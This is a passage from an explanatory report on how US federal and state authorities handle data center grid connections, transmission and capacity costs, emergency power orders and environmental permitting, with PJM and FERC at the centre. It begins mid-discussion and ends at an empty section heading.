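The local utility usually decides, under rules set partly by its state and partly by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The president has no general power to order or refuse a connection. President Trump's Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, has been pressing FERC since October 2025 to speed up connections, so federal policy here has mostly tried to help developers scale.

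### How a data center connects

A company that wants to build in the territory of PJM, the largest US grid operator, starts with the utility that owns the local transmission lines. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The company tells the utility how many megawatts it wants.
2. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra power. Each utility has its own procedure.
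3. If they can't, the utility plans upgrades. PJM checks that these do no harm elsewhere on the system. If the growth also creates a regional problem, PJM plans a larger project to solve it.
4. The utility arranges for PJM to deliver the power, often by adding the data center to the demand it already serves.

The data center is therefore usually the utility's customer, and the utility is PJM's.

CSIS's *Large Load Reform* puts the wait for a grid connection at up to seven years in some regions, while a builder can finish a data center in one or two. PJM has forecast that its peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of them coming from data centers. In January 2026 it lowered the 2030 figure by less than one gigawatt. Some of the demand may never appear, because developers often file speculative requests or request connections for the same project in several places.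 Utilities then waste time studying sites that nobody will build, which delays serious projects.

### What belongs to FERC and what belongs to the states

The Federal Power Act divides the decisions between two levels of government.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How utilities and grid operators study a new customer's effect on interstate transmission | FERC |
| Transmission rates, and how transmission customers share the cost of upgrades | FERC |
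| Prices and terms of wholesale power sales | FERC |
| What a data center pays its utility, and which companies may sell it electricity | The state |
| Where a company may build a data center or power plant | State and local authorities, in most cases |

Electricity moves freely through a connected network, so the law treats almost all high-voltage transmission in the continental United States as interstate, even on lines within a single state. The main exception is most of Texas, where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid with few links to neighboring grids. Wholesale sales there are therefore largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. In 2025 Texas passed its own law on connecting customers with demand of 75 megawatts or more.

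FERC regulates the grid operator for only one of the three largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's ranking, the New Carlisle, Indiana, site in PJM. OpenAI's Abilene site is in ERCOT's territory. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, where the city utility buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that is not part of a regional grid operator.

### How the Energy Secretary gets FERC's attention

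FERC is formally part of the Energy Department, but the energy secretary can't overrule it. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The president nominates them and picks the chair. In February 2025, Trump told independent agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review, so FERC is less insulated from politics than it used to be.

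Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act lets the energy secretary propose a rule to FERC and set a reasonable deadline for a decision. FERC has to consider the proposal but can reject it. In January 2018, all five members, four of them appointed by Trump, rejected a plan from his first energy secretary, Rick Perry, to pay coal and nuclear plants more for keeping fuel on site.

On October 23, 2025, Wright used section 403 to seek standard national procedures for connecting customers with loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission system. These customers would pay the full cost of the upgrades assigned to them, and those willing to cut their use when the grid was short of power would get faster connection studies. Wright also claimed that FERC had jurisdiction over these connections, according to White & Case, a law firm.

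He asked for a final decision by April 30, 2026. On April 16, FERC announced that it agreed the matter was urgent and intended to act. In June, it chose a different method from the one he had proposed.

### Data centers beside power plants

FERC was already dealing with developers who had found another way to shorten the wait by building next to a power plant and taking electricity directly from it. PJM's tariff, the book of rates and terms that FERC approves, didn't specify how much grid service such a site had to buy. According to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, the treatment developers got varied from one utility to another.

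On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that the tariff was unjust and unreasonable for this reason. It also objected to PJM's netting rules, which let customers subtract their own generation from their demand before transmission charges were calculated. JD Supra's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* explains that these rules suited customers like a warehouse with solar panels. A data center with its own large power plant could pay very little for transmission and still draw hundreds of megawatts from the grid when the plant broke down.

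FERC told PJM to offer three new services alongside its ordinary one:

- Interim non-firm service is for a site that wants full service but is still waiting for upgrades. It can draw power when the grid has room.
- Firm contract demand service guarantees a fixed number of megawatts, and the site may not draw more.
- Non-firm contract demand service also has a fixed maximum, but PJM can cut the supply when the grid is short.

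In June 2026 FERC set some of the rates and terms. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) reports that a customer can now net no more than 50 megawatts of demand at one location, with exceptions for existing contracts and some factories. FERC also opened the new services to sites that have their own generation behind the utility's meter. Before a data center can take power from an existing plant, PJM has to study which controls and protective equipment the arrangement needs. The project's developer pays for any upgrades.

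### A 500-megawatt site with its own plant

Suppose a data center uses 500 megawatts and has a 400-megawatt gas plant next door. It reserves 100 megawatts of firm contract demand service. Assume that transmission costs $80,000 per megawatt a year. Assume also that capacity, a payment to power plants for being available when demand peaks, costs $120,000, which is about what PJM's auctions for 2026–27 and 2027–28 produced. The yearly bill for the two is:

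ordinary service: 500 × ($80,000 + $120,000) = $100 million

firm contract demand: 100 × ($80,000 + $120,000) = $20 million

The site saves $80 million a year because PJM plans lines and buys capacity for only a fifth of the site's demand. The site must still pay for the grid electricity it uses and for its own plant. The plant's owner presumably gives up some income, since it can't promise the same 400 megawatts to both the data center and other customers.

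If the plant fails completely, the site can draw only its reserved 100 megawatts from the grid. It must very quickly shut down the other 400 megawatts of computing or switch them to batteries and backup generators. Otherwise, it would draw five times its reservation from lines that PJM had not planned for that load. If the plant has four equal turbines and only one fails, the site still has 300 megawatts of its own power and 100 from the grid, so it needs to shed only 100.

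| Service | What the site contracts for | What it can draw if the whole plant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network service | 500 megawatts | 500 megawatts |
| Interim non-firm | 500 megawatts until the upgrades are ready | Up to 500 if the grid has room |
| Firm contract demand | 100 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Non-firm contract demand | 100 megawatts | Up to 100, or nothing if the grid is short |

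Whether the cheaper service is worth the risk depends on what the computers are doing. A developer can pause a training run and restart it from a saved copy, losing some time. A company that answers customers' questions from the same building would have to move that work elsewhere or stop answering. For another $20 million a year, the company could reserve 200 megawatts, which would let it lose one turbine without shutting anything down.

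### What FERC asked of six grid operators

The December ruling covered only PJM sites with their own generation. On June 18, 2026, FERC addressed large customers in general, issuing separate orders to PJM and the five other regional operators it regulates, which serve California, New England, New York, and much of the Midwest and the central states. The orders required each operator and the utilities that own its lines to justify their current rules or explain how they would fix them.

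In the order to PJM, FERC made a preliminary finding that the tariff was unreasonable because it had no clear process for studying large customers. FERC suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts for connections above 69 kilovolts, instead of Wright's 20 megawatts. It also suggested that:

- applicants pay a nonrefundable fee, make larger commitments as the study advances, and disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere
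- the study take no more than 60 to 90 days
- the study consider equipment that gets more out of existing lines, which companies can often install within one to three years
- large customers supply forecasts and live data on their use, and let PJM disconnect them remotely when reliability requires it

FERC also wanted new services for flexible customers, who can cut their use at certain times. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts and existing customers use 900 on a few hot afternoons but never more than 500 at other times. A new 500-megawatt data center would overload the line only on those afternoons. If it agreed to use no more than 100 megawatts during them, the utility could connect it without building a new line.

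Another category of reform concerned generators that serve a large customer nearby. If a new plant is no more than two substations from a new data center, much of the power travels only a short distance, so studying the two together may show that they need fewer upgrades than either would alone.

The operators had 60 days to respond, until August 17. If they were preparing their own proposals, they could ask by August 3 for a pause of up to 90 days, which could extend the deadline to mid-November, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). FERC also gave them 30 days to report on how they would find enough generation for new large customers.

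### Who pays for the new lines?

Under PJM's existing rules, who pays for grid upgrades depends on how the request reaches PJM. A customer that applies to PJM for new transmission service must pay the full cost of upgrades needed only because of its request. But when a utility adds a data center to the demand it already serves, the cost of local upgrades goes into the transmission rates for the utility's whole zone. PJM spreads the cost of the largest regional lines more widely, allocating half by each zone's share of total demand and half by how much each zone uses the line.

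A zone's rate is roughly its yearly transmission cost divided by its peak demand. An imaginary zone with costs of $720 million a year and a peak of 9,000 megawatts would have the $80,000 rate used above. A developer asks for 1,000 megawatts, and the utility builds upgrades that add $60 million to the zone's yearly cost.

| What the data center ends up using | Rate per megawatt | Change for everyone else |
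|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts | $780 million ÷ 10,000 = $78,000 | 2.5 percent lower |
| 200 megawatts | $780 million ÷ 9,200 = $84,800 | 6 percent higher |
| Nothing, because the developer cancels | $780 million ÷ 9,000 = $86,700 | 8 percent higher |

In this example, the other customers save money if the data center uses more than 750 megawatts. A data center can therefore lower other customers' transmission rates, as developers often point out, but those customers bear the risk that it will use less power than promised.

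Buckeye, an Ohio power supplier, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in electricity demand in the area around Dominion's Virginia network, largely from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

FERC asked PJM why its tariff had no standard agreement for the customer, PJM and the utility to settle in advance how the utility recovers its costs, but it did not order data centers to pay for everything up front. Under such an agreement, the developer in the example could guarantee the $60 million a year. If it then canceled, its payments would bring the rate for everyone else back to $80,000. FERC also wanted utilities to subtract such payments from the costs they recover through rates, so they couldn't collect the same money twice.

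This protects one transmission customer from another, such as a rural cooperative that uses the same lines as the data center's utility. FERC left states to protect households from data centers served by the same utility. Many states are writing special rates for large customers, often with minimum payments. A group of utilities that depend on other companies' lines warned FERC that these payments may never reduce the wholesale transmission rates its members pay.

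### Why FERC didn't write one national rule

FERC explained that the six operators differ too much for "a one-size-fits-all solution". California's doesn't offer the standard transmission services that the others do, and the operators and their utilities divide planning differently in each region. Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central states, already had much of what FERC wanted. FERC had approved the operator's special studies for large customers in January 2026, and in early June it had approved a non-firm service that lets those customers connect for up to seven years while they arrange permanent supply. The suggested 50-megawatt threshold for PJM is similar to Southwest Power Pool's.

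FERC probably also wanted to avoid lawsuits over its authority. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) said the orders shield FERC from such suits for now. Under a national rule based on Wright's proposal, FERC would have claimed control over every large connection to the transmission system, and states could have challenged the rule at once. The June orders changed no tariff, as Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes, so opponents had much less to challenge.

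The Federal Power Act also makes it easier for FERC to approve someone else's proposal than to impose its own. Under section 206, FERC has to show that an existing tariff is unreasonable and then work out a reasonable replacement. Under section 205, the grid operator proposes a change and FERC mainly decides whether it is reasonable. FERC strongly encouraged grid operators to use section 205 and complained that PJM had not yet filed such a proposal for large customers in general.

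The disadvantage is that the orders don't apply to utilities outside the six regions, including most of those in the Southeast. FERC kept Wright's proposal open in case it decides to act there.

### PJM's plan to cut off new data centers first

PJM expected to run short of power from 2027. In July 2026 it announced a package of measures, including a plan that would have required many new large customers either to bring enough new generation to match their demand or to accept losing power before others in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. It thought the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

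FERC's first objection, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, was that PJM had gone too far in telling states and utilities which customers to cut off and how to set rates. Two identical data centers on the same street illustrate the concern about discrimination. They would put the same strain on the grid, but if only one had paid for a new power plant, perhaps hundreds of miles away, PJM would have cut off the other first. PJM could answer that a customer who adds supply has done something to prevent the shortage. That seems a fair reason to treat it better, but it doesn't solve the jurisdictional problem.

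The decision can be reconciled with December's, in which FERC told PJM to offer service that it could interrupt. Sites choose that non-firm service and may get a faster connection or a lower bill in return, whereas under the October plan PJM would have imposed the lower priority on new customers that didn't bring generation. FERC's approval of Southwest Power Pool's non-firm service in June fits the same distinction.

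FERC commissioner David Rosner thought data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency, but he wanted state regulators to make that rule. A few states could do so quickly, but PJM covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, and a data center in one of them can contribute to a shortage in another.

FERC let PJM keep a registry in which utilities report customers that use large amounts of electricity at one site. The registry started on October 12. With it, PJM should know more about where large data centers are and how much electricity they use. That would help PJM plan, and could also help federal officials track how fast AI computing is growing.

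### What the operators proposed in November

The major operators answered the June orders on November 16. PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and generators together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators focused on flexible demand, clearer costs, and rules for customers that bring their own capacity.

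PJM's review would take at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC had suggested. It would also cover power plants, which take longer to study. A combined study could show that a new plant makes a new line unnecessary, but a developer with a site ready to build might still prefer a faster review, even if the result were less efficient.

The proposals on bringing capacity may face the objections that defeated PJM's plan a month earlier, unless the operators make participation voluntary or leave decisions about retail customers to the states. Interested parties had until mid-December to comment. FERC is not known to have ruled on the filings.

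### How far does federal power reach?

The Energy Department argues that a customer connecting directly to the transmission system falls under federal jurisdiction. FERC has required standard procedures for connecting power plants to interstate transmission since 2003, and the department reasons that a 500-megawatt data center uses the same lines and can disturb them just as badly. It also argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow down an industry that the administration considers vital to national security.

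State regulators answer that Congress left retail service to the states, and that a data center buys power at retail, unlike a power plant, which sells it at wholesale. Factories have always asked their local utility for a connection, they argue, and a customer's size doesn't change which government is in charge. They also point out that states have been acting on their own, and their national association, NARUC, sent FERC an account of those efforts in April 2026.

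Utilities' interests differ depending on whether they own transmission lines. Those that do run most of the connection studies and earn a return on what they build, so they have reason to resist a federal process that takes decisions away from them. In June, FERC tried to reassure them that it wouldn't change how PJM and its utilities divide this work. Cooperatives and city utilities that rent space on other companies' lines generally want more federal protection. They mainly worry about paying for upgrades that a data center requested and then never used.

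Data center companies mostly want speed and predictability, whichever government provides them. Microsoft told FERC that the process needed clear rules and timelines. Amazon supported measures against speculative connection requests, which delay its own projects. But these companies could come to dislike parts of a federal process, such as larger deposits and a switch that lets the grid operator disconnect them.

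FERC claims exclusive authority over studying how a large customer affects interstate transmission, but it has declined to decide whether it also controls the connection itself. Its claim over the studies looks fairly strong. A study determines which lines a utility has to build, their cost goes into federal transmission rates, and in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016) the Supreme Court let FERC regulate practices that directly affect wholesale rates. The department's broader claim is riskier, because the Federal Power Act reserves retail sales to the states and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

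The narrower claim also gives developers less than Wright wanted. FERC can require a 90-day study, but it can't make a county approve the site or a state commission approve the contract. Federal permitting changes help with only some of these steps.

A future president who wanted to slow AI development through the grid would face similar limits. FERC has to keep transmission service reasonable and free of undue discrimination. It could therefore justify stricter terms for customers that endanger reliability, but it would struggle to justify a rule against training large models, because training strains a transmission line no more than any other load of the same size and pattern of use. Emergency orders can override some ordinary rules, but only while the emergency lasts.

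## When electricity is short, who is cut off and who pays?

In a shortage, the grid operator decides how much demand to cut, and local utilities decide which customers lose power. The Energy Secretary can order power plants to run, and in January 2026 he also let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers. Everyone who buys electricity in the region pays for new supply, unless regulators assign the cost to the customers who caused the need for it.

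### What the Energy Secretary can order

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, gives the energy secretary emergency powers over electricity. In an emergency, such as a sudden jump in demand or a shortage of fuel, the secretary can order temporary connections between facilities and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity would best meet the emergency. An order can override pollution limits, but one that does so expires within 90 days unless the secretary renews it.

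Orders used to be rare and short. In September 2023, for example, the Energy Department let 17 Texas generating units exceed their pollution limits for four hours on each of two days. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events that led to orders between 2000 and October 2026, 23 of them since the start of 2025.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has used the section in a new way, to keep old plants open past the dates when their owners had planned to close them. The table gives approximate capacities. The Eddystone units burn gas or oil, and the rest burn coal.

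| Plant | Megawatts | First order | Latest known order runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | 1,420 | May 23, 2025 | February 12, 2027 |
| Eddystone 3 and 4, Pennsylvania | 760 | May 30, 2025 | November 20, 2026 |
| Centralia 2, Washington | 730 | December 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 |
| Schahfer 17 and 18, Indiana | 850 | December 23, 2025 | December 18, 2026 |
| Culley 2, Indiana | 100 | December 23, 2025 | December 18, 2026 |
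| Craig 1, Colorado | 450 | December 30, 2025 | December 25, 2026 |
| Stanton 1, Florida | 450 | June 4, 2026 | November 30, 2026 |

The end dates come from the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), which runs to November 13. The grid operators don't appear to have asked for any of these orders.

Wright's case rests partly on a forecast his department published in July 2025. The department expected demand to grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, about half of it from data centers. If companies also closed plants as planned, it projected that the country would be short of power for 817 hours a year, up from about 8. But it projected 270 hours of shortage even if no plant closed, so keeping old plants open would not be enough.

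On September 11, 2026, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously struck down the first Campbell order. Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator, MISO, had reviewed the closure and found enough replacement capacity. According to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), the judges called section 202(c) a "narrow, last-resort backstop". The section applies only to a risk that needs immediate action specifically by the Energy Department, not to a general worry about shortages in five years.

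The department asked for a rehearing on October 26, and 13 states supported the request, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. In November the department ordered Campbell to stay available for another three months anyway. The new order cites a federal report on the previous winter's cold, which is more specific evidence than the court saw before. But the order still replaces a decision that Michigan had already made, so it will probably face the same objection.

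The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026) reports that keeping Campbell available cost its owner $259 million through June 2026, after subtracting revenue from power sales. The owner and its opponents are still arguing at FERC over who should pay. In October, FERC rejected a plan for recovering Centralia's costs.

### Backup generators in the January storm

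Large data centers usually keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would let them use such generators to prevent blackouts. His department estimated that American businesses and institutions had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026).

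The first order covered Texas from January 24 to 27. Orders for PJM and for Duke Energy in the Carolinas began on January 26 and, after extensions, ran to February 2 and 3. An operator could call on the generators only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 energy emergency, which means the operator is cutting off customers or is about to. Generators that serve critical needs, such as defense sites, were exempt.

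Suppose a data center uses 200 megawatts and has 150 megawatts of diesel generators. By running them all, it can keep every computer on while drawing only 50 megawatts from the grid. This relieves the grid as much as shutting down three quarters of its equipment would, but it exposes the neighbors to diesel exhaust, which was the main concern in Wittenberg (2026), *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*.

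The Texas order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01*, directs both the grid operator and the backup generators to comply. In practice, PJM may have relied on willing owners, since Energy Central's *DOE expands use of emergency orders amid winter freeze* refers to "volunteer data centers". PJM obtained further orders of this kind in May, June, July, September and October. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how much the generators ran, so there is no good evidence yet that the 35 gigawatts would be available when needed.

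### Could Wright order a data center to shut down its computers?

Wright would have a weak case for directly ordering a data center to cut its demand. Section 202(c) covers generating and delivering electricity but doesn't mention using it. The backup orders fit the text because running a diesel generator counts as generating electricity. To cut demand, the department would have to argue that its power over "delivery" lets it tell a utility to serve homes instead of the data center. No order since 2000 is known to have done this.

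The Campbell ruling makes the argument harder to defend, because grid operators and utilities can already cut demand without the Energy Department. They did need the department's help with the generators, since they can't lift pollution limits themselves. The January orders were also short, and the operators had asked for them, so they look much more likely to survive a court challenge than the orders for old plants.

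Today, a grid operator such as PJM first calls on customers who have agreed to reduce their use in return for payment. If that isn't enough, it tells each utility how many megawatts to cut. Utilities usually rotate the outages among neighborhoods and try to spare hospitals. Texas also requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets their utility cut them off in such an emergency. PJM wanted to cut off many new data centers first, but FERC rejected that plan in October.

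### When data centers leave the grid by themselves

Data centers can also strain the grid by disconnecting too quickly. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six brief drops in voltage within about 80 seconds. Around 60 data centers switched to their own power, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. Power plants were then producing too much, so operators had to reduce the plants' output and bring the voltage back down.

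The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, published a review of the incident in January 2025. Many of the data centers had equipment that counted voltage drops. After three drops in a minute, the equipment switched the computers to backup power and kept them there until someone reconnected them by hand. This protected each building, but operators had not planned for so many to disconnect from the grid at once.

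The usual remedy is a "ride-through" rule, which requires equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM proposed one for large computing sites on November 16, 2026, to prevent incidents like one in its region on July 22, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). FERC still has to approve it.

NERC issued an alert about large loads in September 2025, recommending better studies and testing of new sites. Utilities had to report how they responded but didn't have to follow the advice. Companies can, however, be fined for breaking NERC's standards. These have traditionally applied to utilities, generators and grid operators, although Congress gave FERC and NERC authority over all "users, owners and operators" of the high-voltage system. A large data center is arguably a user, so NERC could write a ride-through standard that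 applies directly to data centers. FERC would have a stronger legal basis for approving that standard than Wright would have for ordering computers off.

### Why PJM's capacity price rose elevenfold

PJM holds an auction to buy capacity, which is a power plant's promise to be available when demand peaks. Plant owners state the lowest price they will accept, and PJM takes the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every seller gets the price of the most expensive offer PJM accepted.

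A small shortage can therefore be very expensive. In a simplified auction, plants might offer 95 megawatts at $50 per megawatt per day and another 10 at $300. If PJM needs 95 megawatts, it pays $4,750 a day. If it needs 100, about 5 percent more, it pays $300 for every megawatt, and the bill rises more than sixfold to $30,000 a day.

| Year of delivery, from June | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|
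| 2024–25 | $28.92 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 |

The last three prices hit a cap that FERC had approved, but PJM still could not buy enough capacity. It was about 6,600 megawatts short for 2027–28 (roughly 6,500 in its later figures) and 6,831 megawatts short for 2028–29. PJM (2026) notes that the shortfall does not make blackouts certain. It expects capacity in 2028–29 to exceed forecast peak demand by 14.7 percent, compared with a target of about 20 percent.

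Keeping Campbell open cost about $460 per megawatt per day after subtracting the plant's earnings. That is well above PJM's cap, though Campbell is in a different market.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates that data centers added $6.3 billion to the cost of the latest capacity auction, or 38 percent of the $16.4 billion total. Over four auctions, data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion total cost, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). The monitor compares the real auction with a simulated one that leaves out data center demand.

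This is a reasonable way to measure the effect of extra demand on a fixed set of power plants. It probably overstates the effect over a longer period, because some owners would have closed plants if the data centers had never come. Other causes also matter, including the slow connection of new plants and the retirement of about 15 gigawatts since 2022. On the other hand, data centers would have added more to the bill without the price cap.

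### The special auction for new power plants

On January 16, 2026, the White House and governors from PJM's region signed a statement of principles. They asked PJM to hold a one-time auction offering 15-year contracts to new power plants, and to charge the cost to data centers that had not arranged their own supply. They also asked it to extend its price cap.

The statement was not binding. PJM is a private organization that FERC regulates, so the president can't order it to hold an auction, and the governors can't change its tariff. PJM still extended the cap and filed a plan for the auction with FERC on July 31. Once FERC approves such a plan, the companies that supply electricity to customers have to pay their share.

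Winning plants would each receive their own asking price, instead of the highest price for everyone. Their average could not exceed $555 per megawatt-day. If PJM bought the whole 6,831 megawatts at that price, the yearly cost would be:

6,831 × $555 × 365 ≈ $1.4 billion

Paying the $555 price for all the capacity PJM bought in its July auction would have cost about $11.6 billion more a year. The separate auction is a much cheaper way to attract new plants, which could also earn money in PJM's regular market. But the plants don't have to be running until June 2032, so the separate auction may do little for the shortages expected from 2027.

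FERC approved most of PJM's design for a reliability backstop auction on September 29 but suspended the plan until February 28, 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). FERC objected mainly to how PJM would divide the cost. PJM wanted to split it among local utility areas according to their expected growth, but its measure of growth could miss data centers already in its ordinary forecast.

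Suppose two areas each expect 500 megawatts of new data centers, but the earlier forecast already included 400 of the second area's megawatts. PJM would count 500 megawatts as growth in the first area and only 100 in the second, so the first would pay five sixths of their combined bill. Within each area, suppliers would share the cost in proportion to their customers' demand, so households would still pay some of it unless their state stepped in. PJM said the plan depended on states protecting retail customers (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

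PJM planned to file a revised version by October 29. FERC is not known to have approved one.

### What the technology companies promised

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the power their new data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay for reserved power even if they don't use it.

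The pledge is voluntary, and a utility can't collect money under it. To collect money, a utility needs a signed contract or a rate that state regulators have approved. Several utilities have since joined, including Dominion, Exelon and American Electric Power. They can propose suitable rates, but they also profit from building new lines.

The Energy Department has used the pledge to pressure PJM. In October it told FERC that large customers, not households, must pay for the generation their projects require. This was apparently its first such statement to FERC in at least five years (Howland 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*).

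Some companies have begun to arrange their own supply. T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments* reports that Google is paying the firm Voltus to combine up to 100 megawatts of small energy resources at homes and businesses in PJM's region. That is less than 2 percent of PJM's shortfall. No public accounting shows how much each signatory has spent or how much new generation it has brought.

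### What the government measures

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, requires utilities to report how much electricity they sell to homes, businesses, factories and transport. Data centers have no separate category, so officials have to rely on estimates. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, about 4.4 percent of the national total. A Harvard-led study in November 2026 estimated that 403 of the largest companies' data centers used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year. That is an average of only 23 megawatts each, so sites like New Carlisle are still very unusual.

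In March 2026, the EIA announced pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia. Press reports described them as voluntary. A company with embarrassing figures could decline to answer, which would make the results hard to interpret. A 1974 law lets the agency make energy surveys mandatory, and its head reportedly told two senators in April that a mandatory national survey would follow, but the EIA is not known to have started one.

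### Do data centers raise household bills?

In PJM's region they have probably raised them since June 2025, when the first high capacity price took effect. For a household that uses 2.5 kilowatts when the grid's demand peaks, the share of the capacity cost would be about $2.20 a month at the 2024–25 price and $24.70 at the 2028–29 price. State regulators can divide costs differently, so the real effect varies.

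*Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (The Energy News Beat, 2026) reports that New Jersey's utility board called capacity prices "the main driver" of monthly bill increases of $22.67 to $28.02 in June 2025. But Maryland's consumer advocate expected Pepco's customers to pay only $2.50 more a month in 2026–27, and Baltimore Gas and Electric's customers to pay $3.36 less after credits. Pennsylvania's average household bill rose 57 percent between 2020 and 2025. Capacity was cheap for most of that time, so something else must explain much of the increase.

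Nationally, however, states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, according to a 2025 study by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm. When demand grows, a utility with spare plants and lines can spread their cost over more sales. In some states, wildfires, storms and replacing old equipment did more than demand growth to raise prices.

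These results are consistent with PJM's experience, because the data end before its capacity price jumped and PJM no longer has spare plants. In December 2024, Virginia's legislative auditors warned of a similar change in their state. They found that data centers were covering their costs under existing rates, but that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because the utility would have to build so much.

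The evidence therefore supports the claim well for PJM's recent capacity costs, but not for the country as a whole. A data center is more likely to raise its neighbors' bills when the local utility has to build or buy more power and spreads the cost over all its customers. If the utility already has power to spare, bills are more likely to fall.

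## Can permits and environmental law slow a data center, or only speed it up?

Permits and environmental law can slow a data center that burns a lot of fuel, fills wetlands, or depends on federal land or money. Many data centers do none of these things and need little or no federal environmental permission. States, counties and cities make most decisions about land and water. President Trump has used the federal process to speed up construction. The most serious challenge under federal law so far came from a civil rights group that sued xAI over its gas turbines.

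### When a builder needs federal permission

Suppose a company buys farmland for a data center, connects to the grid and city water, and installs emergency diesel generators. The county decides on the zoning, and a state or local agency handles the air permit. Federal officials may never have to approve anything. That changes in three situations.

| What the builder does | Federal law | Who decides |
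|---|---|---|
| Installs turbines or generators that could emit a lot of pollution | Clean Air Act | Usually a state or local agency, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overseeing it |
| Fills a stream or wetland under federal protection | Clean Water Act, section 404 | Army Corps of Engineers |
| Uses federal land, substantial federal money or another federal approval | National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) | The agency that provides it |

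Where the air meets national standards, a gas-turbine plant generally needs the stricter kind of air permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Owners of backup generators can usually stay below that threshold by accepting a limit on running hours. A set of diesel generators with 150 megawatts of capacity emits very roughly a ton of nitrogen oxides an hour. EPA normally assumes an emergency generator might run 500 hours a year, which would mean about 500 tons. A binding limit of 200 hours would reduce that to about 200 tons, and a simpler state permit would be enough.

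Builders can often avoid needing a wetlands permit by moving a building or a road. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court narrowed federal protection to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger waters. In wetlands that are still protected, a general permit from the Army Corps of Engineers lets commercial developers fill up to half an acre.

NEPA requires an agency to study the environmental effects of a major decision before making it, but the agency can still choose a harmful option. In 2023 Congress limited short assessments to one year and full impact statements to two years.

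### How Trump's order shortens reviews

Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025, covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work. The text in Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) also covers power plants, transmission lines, chip factories and other projects that data centers depend on. A project qualifies if it meets any one of four tests:

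- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Any data center that fits the order's definition passes the second test. The $500 million test therefore matters mostly for supporting projects, such as transmission lines, which may use almost no electricity.

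Trump told agencies to look for "categorical exclusions", types of action that normally have too little environmental effect to need a full NEPA review. He also told them to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger NEPA by itself. A company with a $4 billion federal loan could therefore avoid a review if its campus cost $10 billion, but might need one if it cost $7 billion.

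For projects that still need federal permits, a permitting council can publish timetables and coordinate the agencies' work. The Interior and Commerce departments are to do a single study of how common construction work affects endangered species, covering ten years of projects, instead of one for each site. Trump also asked the Army to consider a new general wetlands permit and told EPA to revise its air, water and waste rules.

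These changes could save months on a site that needs federal approval. They do much less for a company waiting for a county zoning vote or a grid connection.

### What the government asks of its tenants

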